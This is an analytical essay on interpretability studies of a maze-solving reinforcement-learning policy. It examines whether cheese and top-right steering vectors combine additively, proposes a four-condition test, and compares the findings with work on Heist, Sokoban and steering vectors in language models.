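Mini and colleagues measured the probability of taking the first step toward the corner at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding the top-right vector with a coefficient of 1 strongly raised this probability. They plot this effect without stating its size, though they do state the size of the cheese vector's effect.

In seeds 0, 2 and 22, the vector sends the mouse to the corner. In seed 0, most of the change is in the upper right quarter of the maze. The network can therefore find the way to the corner in these mazes, even though the unedited mouse does not go there.

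The vector usually has less effect in small mazes, and in seed 1 it changes nothing. Turner says he doesn't know why small mazes are harder to influence. The layout of seed 1, a 3 by 3 maze, partly explains its result. A maze of this size has four cells, and Kruskal's algorithm connects them with three passages, so it is always a single bent corridor, and the only possible fork is at the start. The training region also covers the whole maze, so the mouse may already be going wherever the vector would send it. This does not explain weak effects in mazes of intermediate size.

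The vector from seed 0 also works in seed 2, where the mouse heads for the corner and ignores the cheese. With the same vector in seed 28, the mouse seems to go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. The vector from seed 1 has a stranger effect in seed 60, a larger maze, where the mouse navigates competently to the middle.

Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, surrounded by walls, so the top-right corner of a 3 by 3 maze is near the centre of the 25 by 25 grid. If the vector marks a place in the picture as an open corner, seed 1's vector should attract the mouse to the middle of a large maze, and it does. A vector for a general desire to go to the top right would have sent the mouse there in both mazes. Like the cheese vector, the top-right vector seems to depend on location, though one maze is weak evidence.

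### Increasing the dose

Turner also varied the coefficient by which he multiplied the vector. In seed 0, the results were as follows.

| Coefficient | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor changes |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | Goes up instead of down in the right-most column, with little further change |
| 10 | More likely to go up in the right-most column, mostly unaffected elsewhere |
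| 20 | Much more likely to go down or left on every square |

Turner describes the vector as highly adjustable, with a coefficient of 0.5 giving a little extra attraction and 1 or 2 giving more. The table supports this only for low coefficients, and optimising the coefficient helped no more than it had with the cheese vector.

Suppose the response were linear, so that each unit of the vector shifted the log-odds by the same amount. On a square where the cheese step starts at 80%, with log-odds of about 1.39, a shift of −4 per unit would lower its probability to 35% at a coefficient of 0.5, to 6.8% at 1, and to less than one in a hundred million at 5. Because of the softmax, further changes in the logits would have no visible effect on the probability, so a plot that stops changing between 5 and 10 is compatible with a linear response.

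Weakly affected squares are a better test. If a coefficient of 1 shifts the log-odds of an evenly balanced choice by only 0.3, the probability rises from 50% to 57%, which is hard to see in a plot. A coefficient of 10 would shift them by 3 and raise the probability to 95%. If the response is linear, a large coefficient should therefore change behaviour in parts of the maze where a small one seemed to do nothing. But Turner found the policy mostly unaffected at 10. The policy may already have pointed firmly toward the corner at some of those squares, but it should have changed at squares where it pointed elsewhere.

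The reversal at 20 is the clearest evidence that the response isn't linear, because a linear response can't push the mouse toward the corner at 1 and away from it at 20.

### Why the opposite edits do little

A linear response should also be symmetrical. If subtracting the cheese vector makes the mouse avoid the cheese path, adding it should make the mouse take that path more often. Likewise, subtracting the top-right vector should weaken the pull to the corner. Neither happens much. In seeds 0 and 2, subtracting the top-right vector had almost no effect on the policy, and across 100 mazes it did not lower the probability of the corner step.

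Saturation in the softmax explains only part of this. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median log-odds of the cheese step by 4.93. An equal increase in a typical maze would raise the probability of that step from 81% to 99.8%, so the probabilities had room for an easily visible rise.

The probability of the corner step has less room to fall. Where the cheese step has a probability of 81%, the corner step has at most 19%, so subtracting the top-right vector can lower it by at most 19 percentage points. But the unedited mouse fails to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of mazes with a decision square. In those where it prefers the corner, a linear response to the subtraction would visibly lower the probability of the corner step.

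A ReLU is a better explanation because adding and subtracting the vector can change its output by different amounts. If an open corner raises a ReLU's input from 0 to 1, adding the vector raises the output to 1, but subtracting it lowers the input to −1 and leaves the output at 0. Negative values can bypass the next ReLU through the residual addition, but later ReLUs can still set them to 0.

A few ReLUs can reproduce the whole pattern. Write R(z) for the output of a ReLU with input z. This invented formula gives the extra log-odds in favour of the corner at coefficient k:

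effect(k) = 4 × R(k) − 4 × R(k − 1) − 0.5 × R(k − 10)

The effect is 0 at k = −1, 2 at k = 0.5, 4 at k = 1, 5 and 10, and −1 at k = 20. The formula shows that clipping can produce this pattern, but not that the network works this way. An experimenter could distinguish clipping from softmax saturation by plotting the log-odds against the coefficient in small steps, since saturation would disappear on that scale and clipping would leave kinks.

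One reader of Turner's post proposed a cause in terms of perception. Adding the vector creates an illusion of a path to the extreme top right, whereas subtracting it removes a signal that was not there. A short derivation, which the published accounts do not give, supports this. Let T(x) be the effect of opening the path on the activations when the mouse is at x, so that the top-right vector is T(s). Adding it gives

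A(m, c, x) + T(s) = A(m′, c, x) + [T(s) − T(x)]

The bracket behaves like the error term for the cheese vector. It is zero at the starting square, and it is also zero elsewhere if the new path is far enough from both the starting square and the mouse. In a large maze, adding the vector is therefore equivalent to showing the network a different maze for much of the walk.

This also gives the coefficients a meaning at the starting square. For the top-right vector, 0 corresponds to the original maze and 1 to the maze with the path. For the cheese vector, 0 corresponds to cheese and −1 to no cheese. Both vectors have their strong effects within these ranges, between two patterns that real mazes produce. Outside them, the coefficients would correspond to a path that is less than absent or cheese that is twice as present, and the vectors have little effect until a coefficient very large in magnitude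 disrupts the policy.

A second reader was not convinced, arguing that if the network uses the path to compute a general attraction to the top right, and the edited layer already contains that attraction, then subtracting it should weaken the corner pull whether or not there is a path. On this view, the weak effect of subtraction suggests that the layer contains something closer to the path itself. The reader predicted that the asymmetry might fade at a later layer, where the network is more likely to have computed the attraction. Turner replied that he had tried the cheese vector at every layer and, as he remembered, only this one gave interesting results.

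If the perceptual explanation is right, subtracting the vector should weaken the corner pull in a maze where the path to the extreme top right really is open. This prediction is easy to check. At the starting square, the subtraction must exactly restore the agent's behaviour in the original maze, because it restores the activations from that maze.

In seed 0, adding the cheese vector does increase cheese-seeking in the network that trained with cheese in the top-right 6 by 6 squares. That network has the same architecture, so the architecture does not make the asymmetry inevitable. That network's response to visible cheese may have had more room to grow.

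### Adding one vector while subtracting the other

In the central demonstration, Turner applies both edits at once, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same layer. The mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the top-right corner. Turner calls the effects "roughly additive". The claim in the heading of the paper's appendix is weaker, that the two vectors "sometimes do not destructively interfere". According to the appendix text, applying both vectors successfully combines their qualitative effects.

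The evidence for both statements consists of example vector fields, one for each edit alone and one for the two together. No one has published a measurement of how the two vectors act together across mazes. Mini and colleagues measured each vector separately at 100 decision squares, but not the two combined. The additional measurements released with the announcement of the paper, *Paper*, concern retargeting. Turner guessed that subtracting the cheese vector might make retargeting succeed more often, but he had not tested this.

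Mini and colleagues were surprised that the vectors did not interfere with each other. At the starting square, the convolutional design makes this less surprising. Adding T(s) and subtracting the cheese vector there gives

A(m′, c, s) − A(m, c, s) + A(m, ∅, s)

If no activation at this layer depends on both the cheese and the new path, the path has the same effect with and without the cheese, and the expression equals A(m′, ∅, s), the activations for a maze with the path open and no cheese. The earlier estimate of the network's receptive fields implies that this holds when the cheese is at least about 16 to 18 squares from the new path along a row or column. In such mazes, the combined edit gives the later layers the activations of an ordinary maze, so it would be strange if the mouse did not go to the corner.

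The demonstration shows that two vectors computed separately can serve as separate controls, at least in some mazes, and that the mouse still navigates when both are active. But testing whether their effects on the decision add up requires comparing quantities, which are hard to read from a vector-field plot.

### Why pictures cannot settle it

The following numbers are hypothetical. At one decision square, the agent takes the cheese step with 80% probability and the corner step with 20%. Subtracting the cheese vector lowers the log-odds of cheese over corner by 4, and adding the top-right vector lowers them by 2. In one version of the network the two shifts add, while in the other only the larger shift takes effect.

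| Condition | Cheese step if the shifts add | Cheese step if the larger shift wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither edit | 80% | 80% |
| Cheese vector subtracted | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Top-right vector added | 35% | 35% |
| Both edits | 1.0% | 6.8% |
| Interaction contrast in log-odds | 0 | +2 |

The two versions differ only when both edits are active. On a square where the cheese lies to the left and the corner path leads right, the arrow is 0.98 long in the additive network and 0.86 long in the other. Where the corner path leads right and the cheese path leads up, the arrow tilts upward by about 0.6 degrees in the additive network and 4 degrees in the other. In both cases, both networks show a long arrow toward the corner, so a reader would conclude that the effects have combined.

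In the second network, however, adding the top-right vector has no further effect after subtracting the cheese vector. The log-odds are −4.6 if the shifts add and −2.6 if they do not, a difference equal to the top-right vector's entire effect. This difference is hardest to see in plots of mazes where both edits work well, which are also the mazes that make the most convincing illustrations.

The mouse's destination is slightly better evidence. In a maze like seed 0, where the mouse stops short of the corner without the top-right vector, a mouse that avoids the cheese and reaches the corner must be responding to both edits. This rules out one edit cancelling the other everywhere. It does not show that their effects add on any one square, because the cheese vector could determine the choice at the decision square while the top-right vector determines the route near the corner.

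### The missing experiment

A reader of Turner's post wrote the claim as an equation. Let f be the network's output as a function of its activations, and let diff(p, q) be the change in f when the experimenter adds p times the cheese vector and q times the top-right vector. If the effects combine additively, then

diff(p, q) = diff(p, 0) + diff(0, q)

With log-odds as the output, the left side minus the right side is the interaction contrast. The reader noted that Turner's claim seemed to cover only negative p and positive q, neither of them too large, and found it odd that the boundaries should fall so close to zero. The experiment that would test this equation is small:

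1. Choose at least 100 mazes with decision squares in advance, including small mazes and mazes where the mouse ignores the cheese.
2. Compute both vectors for each maze, with the cheese present in both images used for the top-right vector.
3. At the decision square, record the log-odds of the cheese step over the corner step with neither edit, with each edit alone, and with both.
4. Repeat this with coefficients such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, negative for the cheese vector and positive for the top-right vector.
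5. Report the contrast for every maze as well as the average, and compare it with the size of the smaller single effect.

Computing the vectors takes three single-step runs of the network per maze, and testing the four conditions takes four more at each dose. With one dose, 100 mazes would need 700 runs. The network outputs its probabilities directly, so the measurement has no sampling noise, and a difference between log-odds of −4.6 and −2.6 is easy to detect.

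Step 2 guards against the problem in the paper's formula. Suppose the influences add perfectly, with a cheese contribution of 2 and a corner contribution of 1, and the top-right vector is meant to raise the corner contribution to 3. If that vector also removes the cheese contribution, the log-odds are 1 with neither edit, −1 with the cheese vector subtracted, and −3 with the top-right vector added. They are also −3 with both edits if removing the cheese contribution twice has no more effect than removing it once. The contrast is then −3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 2, so an experimenter would report an interaction that came entirely from the way the vector was made.

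Weaker doses keep the activations between patterns that real mazes produce, at least at the start, and keep the probabilities in a range where differences are visible on a plot. In the hypothetical case, half doses might halve the shifts to −2 and −1. Applying both edits together would then give the cheese step a probability of 17% if the shifts add and 35% if only the larger one takes effect, compared with 1.0% and 6.8% at full strength.

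Very weak doses would not be a useful test of additivity. After the edited layer, the network computes its logits with weighted sums, additions, ReLUs and max pooling, so the logits are a piecewise linear function of that layer's activations. If the doses are so weak that all four conditions fall within one linear piece, the logits add exactly, whatever the network has learned. The useful doses are large enough to change the mouse's decision but too small to disrupt its navigation. A contrast that stays near zero across that range would be evidence of additivity, while one that grows with the dose would show where additivity breaks down.

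Pooling outputs into actions can also produce a nonzero contrast even when the edits' effects on every logit add. Of the 15 outputs, three map to each of two moves, one maps to each of the other two moves, and seven map to doing nothing. Suppose a move has two outputs with logits of 0, one edit raises the first by 3, and the other edit raises the second by 3. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is 0.69 with neither edit, 3.05 with either and 3.69 with both, which gives a contrast of −1.71. The experimenter should also compute the contrast for pairs of single outputs to avoid mistaking this effect for an interaction between influences.

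At full strength, the experimenter could replace the vectors with four images of the same maze, with and without the cheese and with and without the path to the extreme top right, keeping the mouse on the decision square in all four. Every activation would come from a picture of a maze, so the vectors would introduce no error. If opening the path shifts the log-odds by the same amount whether or not the cheese is there, the two influences add in that maze. If the shift is smaller when the cheese is absent, the later layers combine them in some other way, even though the vectors appear to work well together.

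## How competing signals become an action

Both steering vectors act about halfway through the network. Seven more convolutions follow before the fully connected layers choose a move, and somewhere in these later layers the network has to turn the location held in the cheese-tracking channels into a direction. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a final project for the AI safety training programme ARENA, looks for that direction in the last convolutional layer. By then, a third round of pooling has shrunk each channel to 8 by 8. A ReLU has also set all negative values to zero, so the paper measures how active a channel is by adding up its activations.

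### Channels that signal a direction

The experiment compared the network's activations in two mazes that differ by a single wall. In the first, the mouse has to go up to reach the cheese, and in the second it has to go right. Any part of the network with the same activations in both mazes can't carry that difference. Channel 121's activations differed the most. Rotating the two mazes gives eight cases, and the mouse has to go up in two of them. The channel's activations summed to 36.7 and 35.3 in those two cases and to between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. Its high values occur only around the mouse's position.

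The author then listed the ten channels with the largest effects and gave each a tentative meaning. Channels 121 and 71 signal up, 73 right, 80 and 112 left, and 17 and 123 down. The other three seem to stand for a pair of directions, such as down or left for channel 21. Only the readings of 121 and 73 have been through a check on random mazes. (Each layer numbers its channels afresh, so channel 7 on the full list has nothing to do with the cheese-tracking channel of that number.)

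All ten channels have directional meanings partly because of the search method. The two mazes differ in the direction of the cheese, so a channel that signalled "cheese is near" would have been equally active in both and not stood out. A channel that signalled the direction of the cheese and ignored the corner would have stood out, but telling it apart from a plain "go up" channel requires mazes where the cheese and the corner lie in different directions.

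### One signal, two destinations

The author ran that comparison on 25-by-25 mazes with the mouse on the decision square, keeping only cases where the channel's sum exceeded 30. The comparison for channel 121 included 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with it elsewhere. The table shows whether the policy's most probable move matched the channel's direction, and where that direction led.

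| Most probable move, and where the signalled direction led | 121 (up), cheese in training region | 121 (up), cheese elsewhere | 73 (right), cheese in training region | 73 (right), cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the signal, toward the cheese | 99.5% | 34.7% | 98% | 33% |
| Matches the signal, toward the corner | 0.2% | 60.4% | 0% | 65% |
| Differs, signal led to the cheese | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
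| Differs, signal led to the corner | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |

In training-like mazes, a high sum almost always means that the cheese lies that way. In unfamiliar mazes, a high sum more often marks the path to the corner, yet the mouse still goes up in 95% of cases for channel 121 and right in 98% for channel 73. The author infers that the fully connected layers respond to a high sum the same way everywhere, as if it meant "the path to the cheese is up". On this account, the error occurs earlier, when the channel activates for the path to the corner.

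The author warns that the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar mazes is probably exaggerated. Decision squares in the training-like mazes are closer to the cheese and the corner on average, and the comparison did not control for this. The 60.4% and 65% also lack a baseline. The corner lies above and to the right of nearly every decision square, so the path to it may often start with a move up or right regardless of the channel's activity. Testing whether a high sum favours the corner would require the same percentages for all decision squares, including those where the channel has little activity.

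The mouse does not always make the move that a high sum favors. When channel 121 pointed to the cheese in unfamiliar mazes, the mouse went up in 34.7 of 39.1 cases per hundred, or 89%. When it pointed to the corner, the mouse went up in 60.4 of 60.9, or 99%. With channel 73, the mouse went right in all of the 33 cases per hundred where the cheese lay that way and in 65 of the 67 where the corner did. This counts against a separate pull toward the corner as the explanation for channel 121's lower rate with the cheese. The sums above 30 may also have been lower, on average, when they pointed to the cheese.

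Channel 121 is less likely to show the way to the cheese when the cheese is farther from the corner, which agrees with the regressions on the mouse's behaviour. Resampling had suggested that this distance takes effect after the cheese-tracking channels. Distant cheese is already less likely to determine the signal by the last convolutional layer, so much of the dependence on context seems to arise in the seven convolutions between the cheese-tracking channels and that layer.

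### Switching the channels off

So far the evidence is correlational. To test whether channel 121 causes upward moves, the author placed the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes and compared complete runs of the ordinary network with runs in which every activation in the channel was zero. The mouse seldom needs to go up to reach cheese in that corner, so the signal should mostly do harm. (These mazes were 15 by 15, because in the largest ones the mouse hardly ever reaches cheese placed there.)

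| | Ordinary network reached the cheese | Ordinary network did not |
|---|---|---|
| Edited network reached the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited network did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

Success rose from 40% to 52%. The four entries add up to only 98%, and the study doesn't explain the gap. Even if the missing 2% were all mazes in which only the ordinary network succeeded, the edit would still have raised success by about ten percentage points. Since the mouse draws its moves at random, two runs of the same network would also differ in some mazes, but about equally often in each direction. The edit turned failure into success in 157 mazes and success into failure in 35, far too large a difference to be due to chance.

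Channel 121 therefore pushes the mouse up, but the mistake may not originate there. If earlier layers have already selected the corner, the channel may only carry the first step of that route to the output, and switching it off would still help the mouse reach the cheese.

The edit also did not remove a "corner goal". If the cheese were at the top left, zeroing the same channel should make the mouse less successful, because it would need to go up more often. The study does not include this case, which would be informative and easy to add.

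In another experiment the author zeroed, all at once, the sixteen channels that seemed most important for the original pair of mazes. The vector field changed a great deal, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese rather than the corner. The author concludes only that the information is spread over many channels, much as Mini and colleagues found for the location of the cheese. The author also acknowledges a further weakness in the test. Zero is a normal value for channels like 121 and 21, but channel 7 ranges from about 20 to 55, so zeroing it produces a state that the later layers never receive in ordinary use.

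If the sixteen channels mainly encode directions, removing their "up" and "right" signals weakens any route that uses those moves, so there was no strong reason to expect the mouse to head for the corner instead of the cheese. That switch would be expected only if the channels had affected only the mouse's pursuit of the cheese.

### A sum that every such network computes

The author hypothesises that many components each push for an action, the last layers aggregate these pushes, and the mouse steps towards the cheese if the total for that step exceeds the total for a step towards the corner. A commenter recognised this as shard theory. The author agreed but had not had the theory in mind while writing, which makes the resemblance more interesting. However, the aggregation is weak evidence because the network's design already guarantees a form of it.

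Two fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer, with a ReLU between them, and the second computes the logits. Write h_j for the value of hidden unit j after that ReLU. The logit of output k is

logit_k = b_k + sum over hidden units j of w_kj × h_j

where the weights w_kj and the constant b_k are fixed after training. The log-odds between two outputs are therefore a weighted sum of the h_j too, plus a constant. This is true of any network whose last layer is linear, including one with random weights that has never seen a maze. It is also why the additive account needed restrictions, such as a small number of influences named in advance.

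Even the direction channels' effects on the logits are not guaranteed to add, because the channels' activations must pass through the first fully connected layer and its ReLU. The effects of zeroing channel 121 and zeroing channel 73 are certain to add in the logits only if no hidden unit switches on or off when either or both channels are zeroed.

Suppose the influences do add, and the log-odds of up over right are 0.1 times the sum of channel 121 minus 0.1 times the sum of channel 73. If the two sums are 30 and 20, the log-odds are 1. These numbers are invented, and the probabilities below leave out moves other than up and right.

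| | Cheese step, unedited | Cheese step, channel 121 zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese up, corner right | 73% | 12% |
| Cheese right, corner up | 27% | 88% |

The readout is perfectly additive in both mazes, and the edit lowers the log-odds of up over right by 3 in both. Yet the edit makes the mouse avoid the cheese in one maze and seek it in the other. The terms being added are directions, which can serve either goal. In shard theory, the influences that compete to control behavior come from past rewards, such as reaching cheese, so a sum over directions is not a sum of the influences the theory describes.

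### Where the two goals could combine

Additive goals remain possible, but they would have to combine before or within the direction channels. The cheese and the corner could each activate the channel for the first step of their own route. At a decision square where the route to the cheese goes up and the route to the corner goes right, channels 121 and 73 would both be active, and the fully connected layers would weigh them against each other. Alternatively, earlier layers could select a single destination and activate only the channel that leads there. The goals' influences would then not add, even though the final layer would still sum its inputs.

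The published tables cannot distinguish between these versions because they cover one channel at a time. One could record both channels together at decision squares where one path leads up and the other right. If both sums are often high at the same time, competition continues in the last convolutional layer. If one is nearly always close to zero, the competition has mostly ended before that layer. Even the first result would not show how strongly each goal affects the other's channel.

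The four-condition test can help locate an interaction if the experimenter calculates the interaction contrast for the sums of channels 121 and 73 as well as for the log-odds. A nonzero contrast in the channels would show that the edits had already interacted in the convolutional layers. If the contrast were zero in every activation of the last convolutional layer but not in the log-odds, the interaction would have to come from the fully connected layers or from the way outputs become actions.

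### Fifteen outputs for five actions

The last possible source of interaction, the pooling of outputs into actions, has nothing to do with goals. Three outputs move the mouse left, three right, one up and one down, and the other seven do nothing. The probability of an action is the total over its outputs. If u is the logit for up and r1, r2 and r3 are the logits for right, then

log(P(right) / P(up)) = log(e^r1 + e^r2 + e^r3) − u

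The right-hand side is linear in u but not in r1, r2 and r3, so additive effects on the logits can still give a nonzero contrast in the log-odds. The contrast was negative in the earlier example, where the edits raised different outputs of the same move, but it can also be positive. For example, if r1, r2 and r3 start at 0 and two edits each raise r1 by 2, the logarithm of the sum is 1.10 with neither edit, 2.24 with either one alone and 4.04 with both, a contrast of +0.66.

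Pooling does no harm if each edit shifts the three outputs for right by the same amount, because a common shift d comes out of the logarithm as +d. It also does little harm if one output is so much more probable than the other two that they hardly contribute. Training does not require either condition, since the three outputs have the same effect on the mouse and earn the same reward. Comparing the fifteen logits before and after an edit would show whether either condition holds.

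The pooling also breaks the symmetry between up and right, because right has three logits and up has only one. The two directions are fully symmetrical in the environment, which was the author's explanation for why the data for channels 73 and 121 were so alike that a triple check seemed necessary. If all fifteen logits were equal, the mouse would go right 20% of the time, go up 7% of the time and do nothing 47% of the time. For up to be as probable as right, its logit has to exceed three equal logits for right by log 3, or about 1.1.

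Up and down have one output each, so the log-odds between them are the difference between two logits. A test of additivity could therefore start with decision squares that the mouse enters from the side, where one vertical direction leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. Pooling could not cause a nonzero contrast at these squares.

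## How far the findings carry over

Later work extends the maze study to networks with other training regions, agents that play other games, and language models. Most of this work shows that researchers can steer a network by editing its activations. Few studies test whether two influences add up, and their results are mixed.

### The other fourteen maze networks

The other fourteen networks differ from the n = 5 network only in the size of the training region. Turner had avoided looking at their results so that he could test his own forecasts. He gave an 80% probability that subtracting the cheese vector would clearly work in at least seven of them. He counted the edit as working if it substantially reduced the number of arrows pointing to the cheese in mazes where the mouse goes to the cheese.

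The edit worked in twelve networks. Turner calls the n = 1 result a vacuous success because that network never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to remove. He calls n = 2 somewhat ambiguous because that network only rarely moves toward the cheese. The result was less clean in the n = 14 network, where the unedited mouse heads for the cheese from across the maze and the edited mouse weakly avoids it. Hiding the cheese should leave a mouse indifferent to it, so the vector measured at the start probably overstates the cheese's effect elsewhere. Turner suggests subtracting a smaller multiple of the vector.

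Mini and colleagues also repeated their regression on the three chosen distances for n = 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes per network. They left out n = 1 and n = 2 because those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 region.

| Distance | Negative | Zero | Positive | Range of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 13 | 0 | 0 | −2.286 to −1.212 |
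| Cheese to decision square, steps | 13 | 0 | 0 | −1.606 to −0.276 |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 9 | 3 | 1 | −0.745 to +0.150 |

The coefficients for the first two distances have the same signs in every network. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is zero at n = 3, 11 and 12, positive at n = 14, and most negative at n = 5, the network that the team studied most.

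The samples are about a tenth the size of the main one, so standard errors are roughly three times as large. Mini and colleagues fitted the n = 5 network on both the large and the small sample, which allows a direct comparison. The coefficient for steps to the cheese is −0.577 in the large sample and −0.348 in the small one, while the coefficient for straight-line distance is −0.516 and −0.745. In each sample the two coefficients add up to −1.093, so the combined effect of being far from the cheese is the same and only the split between the two distances differs. This is expected when the distances are so closely correlated.

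The sum is therefore a better basis for comparing networks. It is negative in all thirteen, from −0.593 at n = 14 to −1.930 at n = 6. Greater distance from the cheese makes each network less likely to go there, but the table can't establish that straight-line distance has an effect of its own.

The coefficients for the cheese's distance from the corner do not weaken as the training region grows, averaging −1.59 for n = 3 to 8 and −1.74 for n = 10 to 15. This isn't clear evidence against shard theory, because a larger region could shift the distance at which the cheese stops influencing the agent without making the change more gradual. In a logistic regression, that shift would appear in the intercept, which the table leaves out.

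These checks concern the cheese vector and the mouse's behaviour, so they extend the evidence for steering and context-dependence but not for additivity. The four-condition test would need 9,100 runs at one dose for all thirteen. Turner also mentioned that Mini trained new networks of the same design and saw similar behaviour, so the behaviour is less likely to be a fluke of the original training runs. A different architecture or task could still give a different result.

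### An agent with four targets

In Heist, the agent collects blue, green and red keys before the gem. The master's thesis on this game used a network with five convolutional layers, smaller than the one in the maze study, and trained it for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels. To give the agent a free choice, the thesis used a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, in random positions. The unedited agent still took the blue key first 93% of the time.

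The maze study's method for steering toward or away from an object was far less effective here than a cruder edit that added the same number to every activation in a layer.

| Layer edited | Number added | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Late (conv4a) | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| Late (conv4a) | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| Early (conv2a) | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| Early (conv2a) | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |

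The author explains most of this by spatial gating. Strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise toward zero as it collects the objects there. In one run, the average activation of channel 18 in the late layer rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a positive number therefore imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key would already be gone. The author is unsure why subtracting a number leads to the red key.

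In a more selective experiment, the author set the activations to zero in three regions of the cross maze, and the agent always went to an object in the part left unchanged. Zeroing the activations in a region repelled the agent from it whichever object was there, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce the effect every time. This supports the idea that negative values mark places worth visiting. The author also describes negative values as suppressing future targets, which fits the experiment less well, because removing the suppression from a region should attract the agent to it.

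The four objects share channels, so a uniform shift changes the signal for all of them and can't be used to edit a single influence.

The succession of targets in the table may look like evidence against additivity, but a linear response could also produce it. Suppose the agent chooses among three objects by a softmax over these invented scores, where c is the number added:

blue = 0

green = 2c − 2

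red = 4c − 8

The agent chooses blue 88% of the time at c = 0, green 79% of the time at c = 2 and red 88% of the time at c = 4. How often it chooses green rises and then falls, even though each score is a straight line in c. The three-region experiment doesn't test additivity either, since almost any decision rule would send the agent to the only place still marked. A better test would zero one arm and measure the odds between two of the others. If each object has its own score and a softmax turns the scores into a choice, those odds should stay the same. If they change, the edit has affected more than one target, or the targets interact.

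### Suppression in a Sokoban network

Competition between plans is easier to see in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a network trained by reinforcement learning plans its moves in the game. Unlike the maze network, this one is recurrent. It runs through its three recurrent convolutional layers three times before each move.

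The plans of the box-pushing agent are visible in what Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels. Each of the simplest ones stands for a direction, and a high value on a square means that a box or the player will move that way from there. When the team erased the stored values of all 59 path channels, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The team also tried to change the agent's next move by editing the channels for box and player movements, and succeeded in 88.1% of cases.

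The network builds a path forward from the box and backward from the target simultaneously. When two paths need different moves on the same square, the weights between the channels subtract each direction's activation from the others', so the strongest direction soon suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but a slight advantage for one eliminated the other within about two steps. Removing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active, which is good evidence that those weights cause the suppression. The team found the same mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

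An invented example shows why such a mechanism would fail the test for additivity. Suppose that in each round a route's new value is twice its old value minus its rival's old value, with negative results set to zero. Starting values of 1.0 and 0.9 become 1.1 and 0.8, then 1.4 and 0.5, then 2.3 and 0. Now suppose two edits each add 0.06 to the weaker route's starting value. Either edit alone raises it to 0.96, which doesn't change the final choice, but both together raise it to 1.02, which reverses the choice.

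The network still adds some influences together. Within a path channel, convolutions sum signals from the box, the target and nearby obstacles, and a negative signal from an obstacle can cancel a positive one that would extend the path. The suppression also applies only to moves the network is about to make. Separate long-term channels can hold a plan for a second box that will later cross the same square in another direction, without either plan suppressing the other.

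In the Sokoban tests, the competing routes lead a box to the same target. The maze agent instead chooses between two destinations, and its network computes each move in a single pass. The Sokoban result therefore doesn't show that the cheese and the corner suppress each other, though it does show that reinforcement learning can produce a near-switch inside a convolutional network. That makes the missing measurement at the maze agent's decision squares more important.

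### From mazes to language models

Turner's team moved on to language models in early 2023. Turner had conjectured that a similar subtraction could change what a language model pursues, for instance by using a "niceness vector" computed from two contrasting prompts. He put the chance that such edits would work at 60%, lowered it to 35% in early March and raised it to 65% five days later after further results. In August, he and others published a method called activation addition, which adds such differences to a language model's activations as it generates text. Mini and colleagues credit the general idea to a 2022 paper on steering vectors in language models.

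Turner's hopes depended partly on combining vectors. If ten vectors combine without interfering, switching each on or off gives 2^10 = 1,024 configurations, and setting each to one of five strengths gives nearly ten million. If they interfere, someone has to test the combinations separately.

Some interference follows from geometry alone. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. When someone adds two vectors of length 1, the sum's component along either vector is

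1 + cosine

*ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone at one layer of a language model, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If the vectors had equal lengths, adding the expert vector would cancel almost half of the concise one, leaving 0.55 of its length in that direction. Adding the empathetic vector to the casual one would increase the contribution in the casual direction to 1.46 times its original length. Real vectors also differ in length, so the longest can dominate the sum.

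The maze agent avoids this problem when the cheese is far from the newly opened corner path, because the cheese vector and the top-right vector then change different positions in the grid and their cosine is exactly zero. Steering vectors in a language model usually act on the same activations whatever the behaviour, so they aren't spatially separated in this way. The apparent success of combining vectors in the maze agent may be partly due to the layout of the maze.

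### Combined vectors in language models

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined a vector for the language of an answer with one for conciseness. They used four models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and added each vector at a layer where it worked well alone. Their score combined the share of answers in the requested language, the reduction in length and the relevance of the answers. On average, the two vectors together scored lower than a prompt that asked for a brief answer in that language.

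The two vectors were nearly perpendicular at most layers but overlapped slightly at late ones. Another pair, closer to perpendicular, combined more reliably. Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. Their comparison covers few kinds of behaviour. Even exactly perpendicular vectors might not have additive effects, because the two changes together can affect a later ReLU's output in a way that neither does alone.

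Whether a method beats a prompt is also weak evidence about additivity. Testing additivity requires comparing the joint effect with the separate ones. *PERSONA* (2026) made this comparison by adding a vector for inventiveness to one for nervousness. Each intended effect persisted in the combined vector, which scored 87.9 for inventiveness and 44.8 for nervousness, compared with 88.4 and 45.6 for the separate vectors.

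The measurement nearest to the four-condition test concerns a side effect, carelessness. Its score was 2.8 with no vector, 3.5 with the inventive one, 10.5 with the nervous one and 11.2 with both. The interaction contrast is

11.2 − 3.5 − 10.5 + 2.8 = 0

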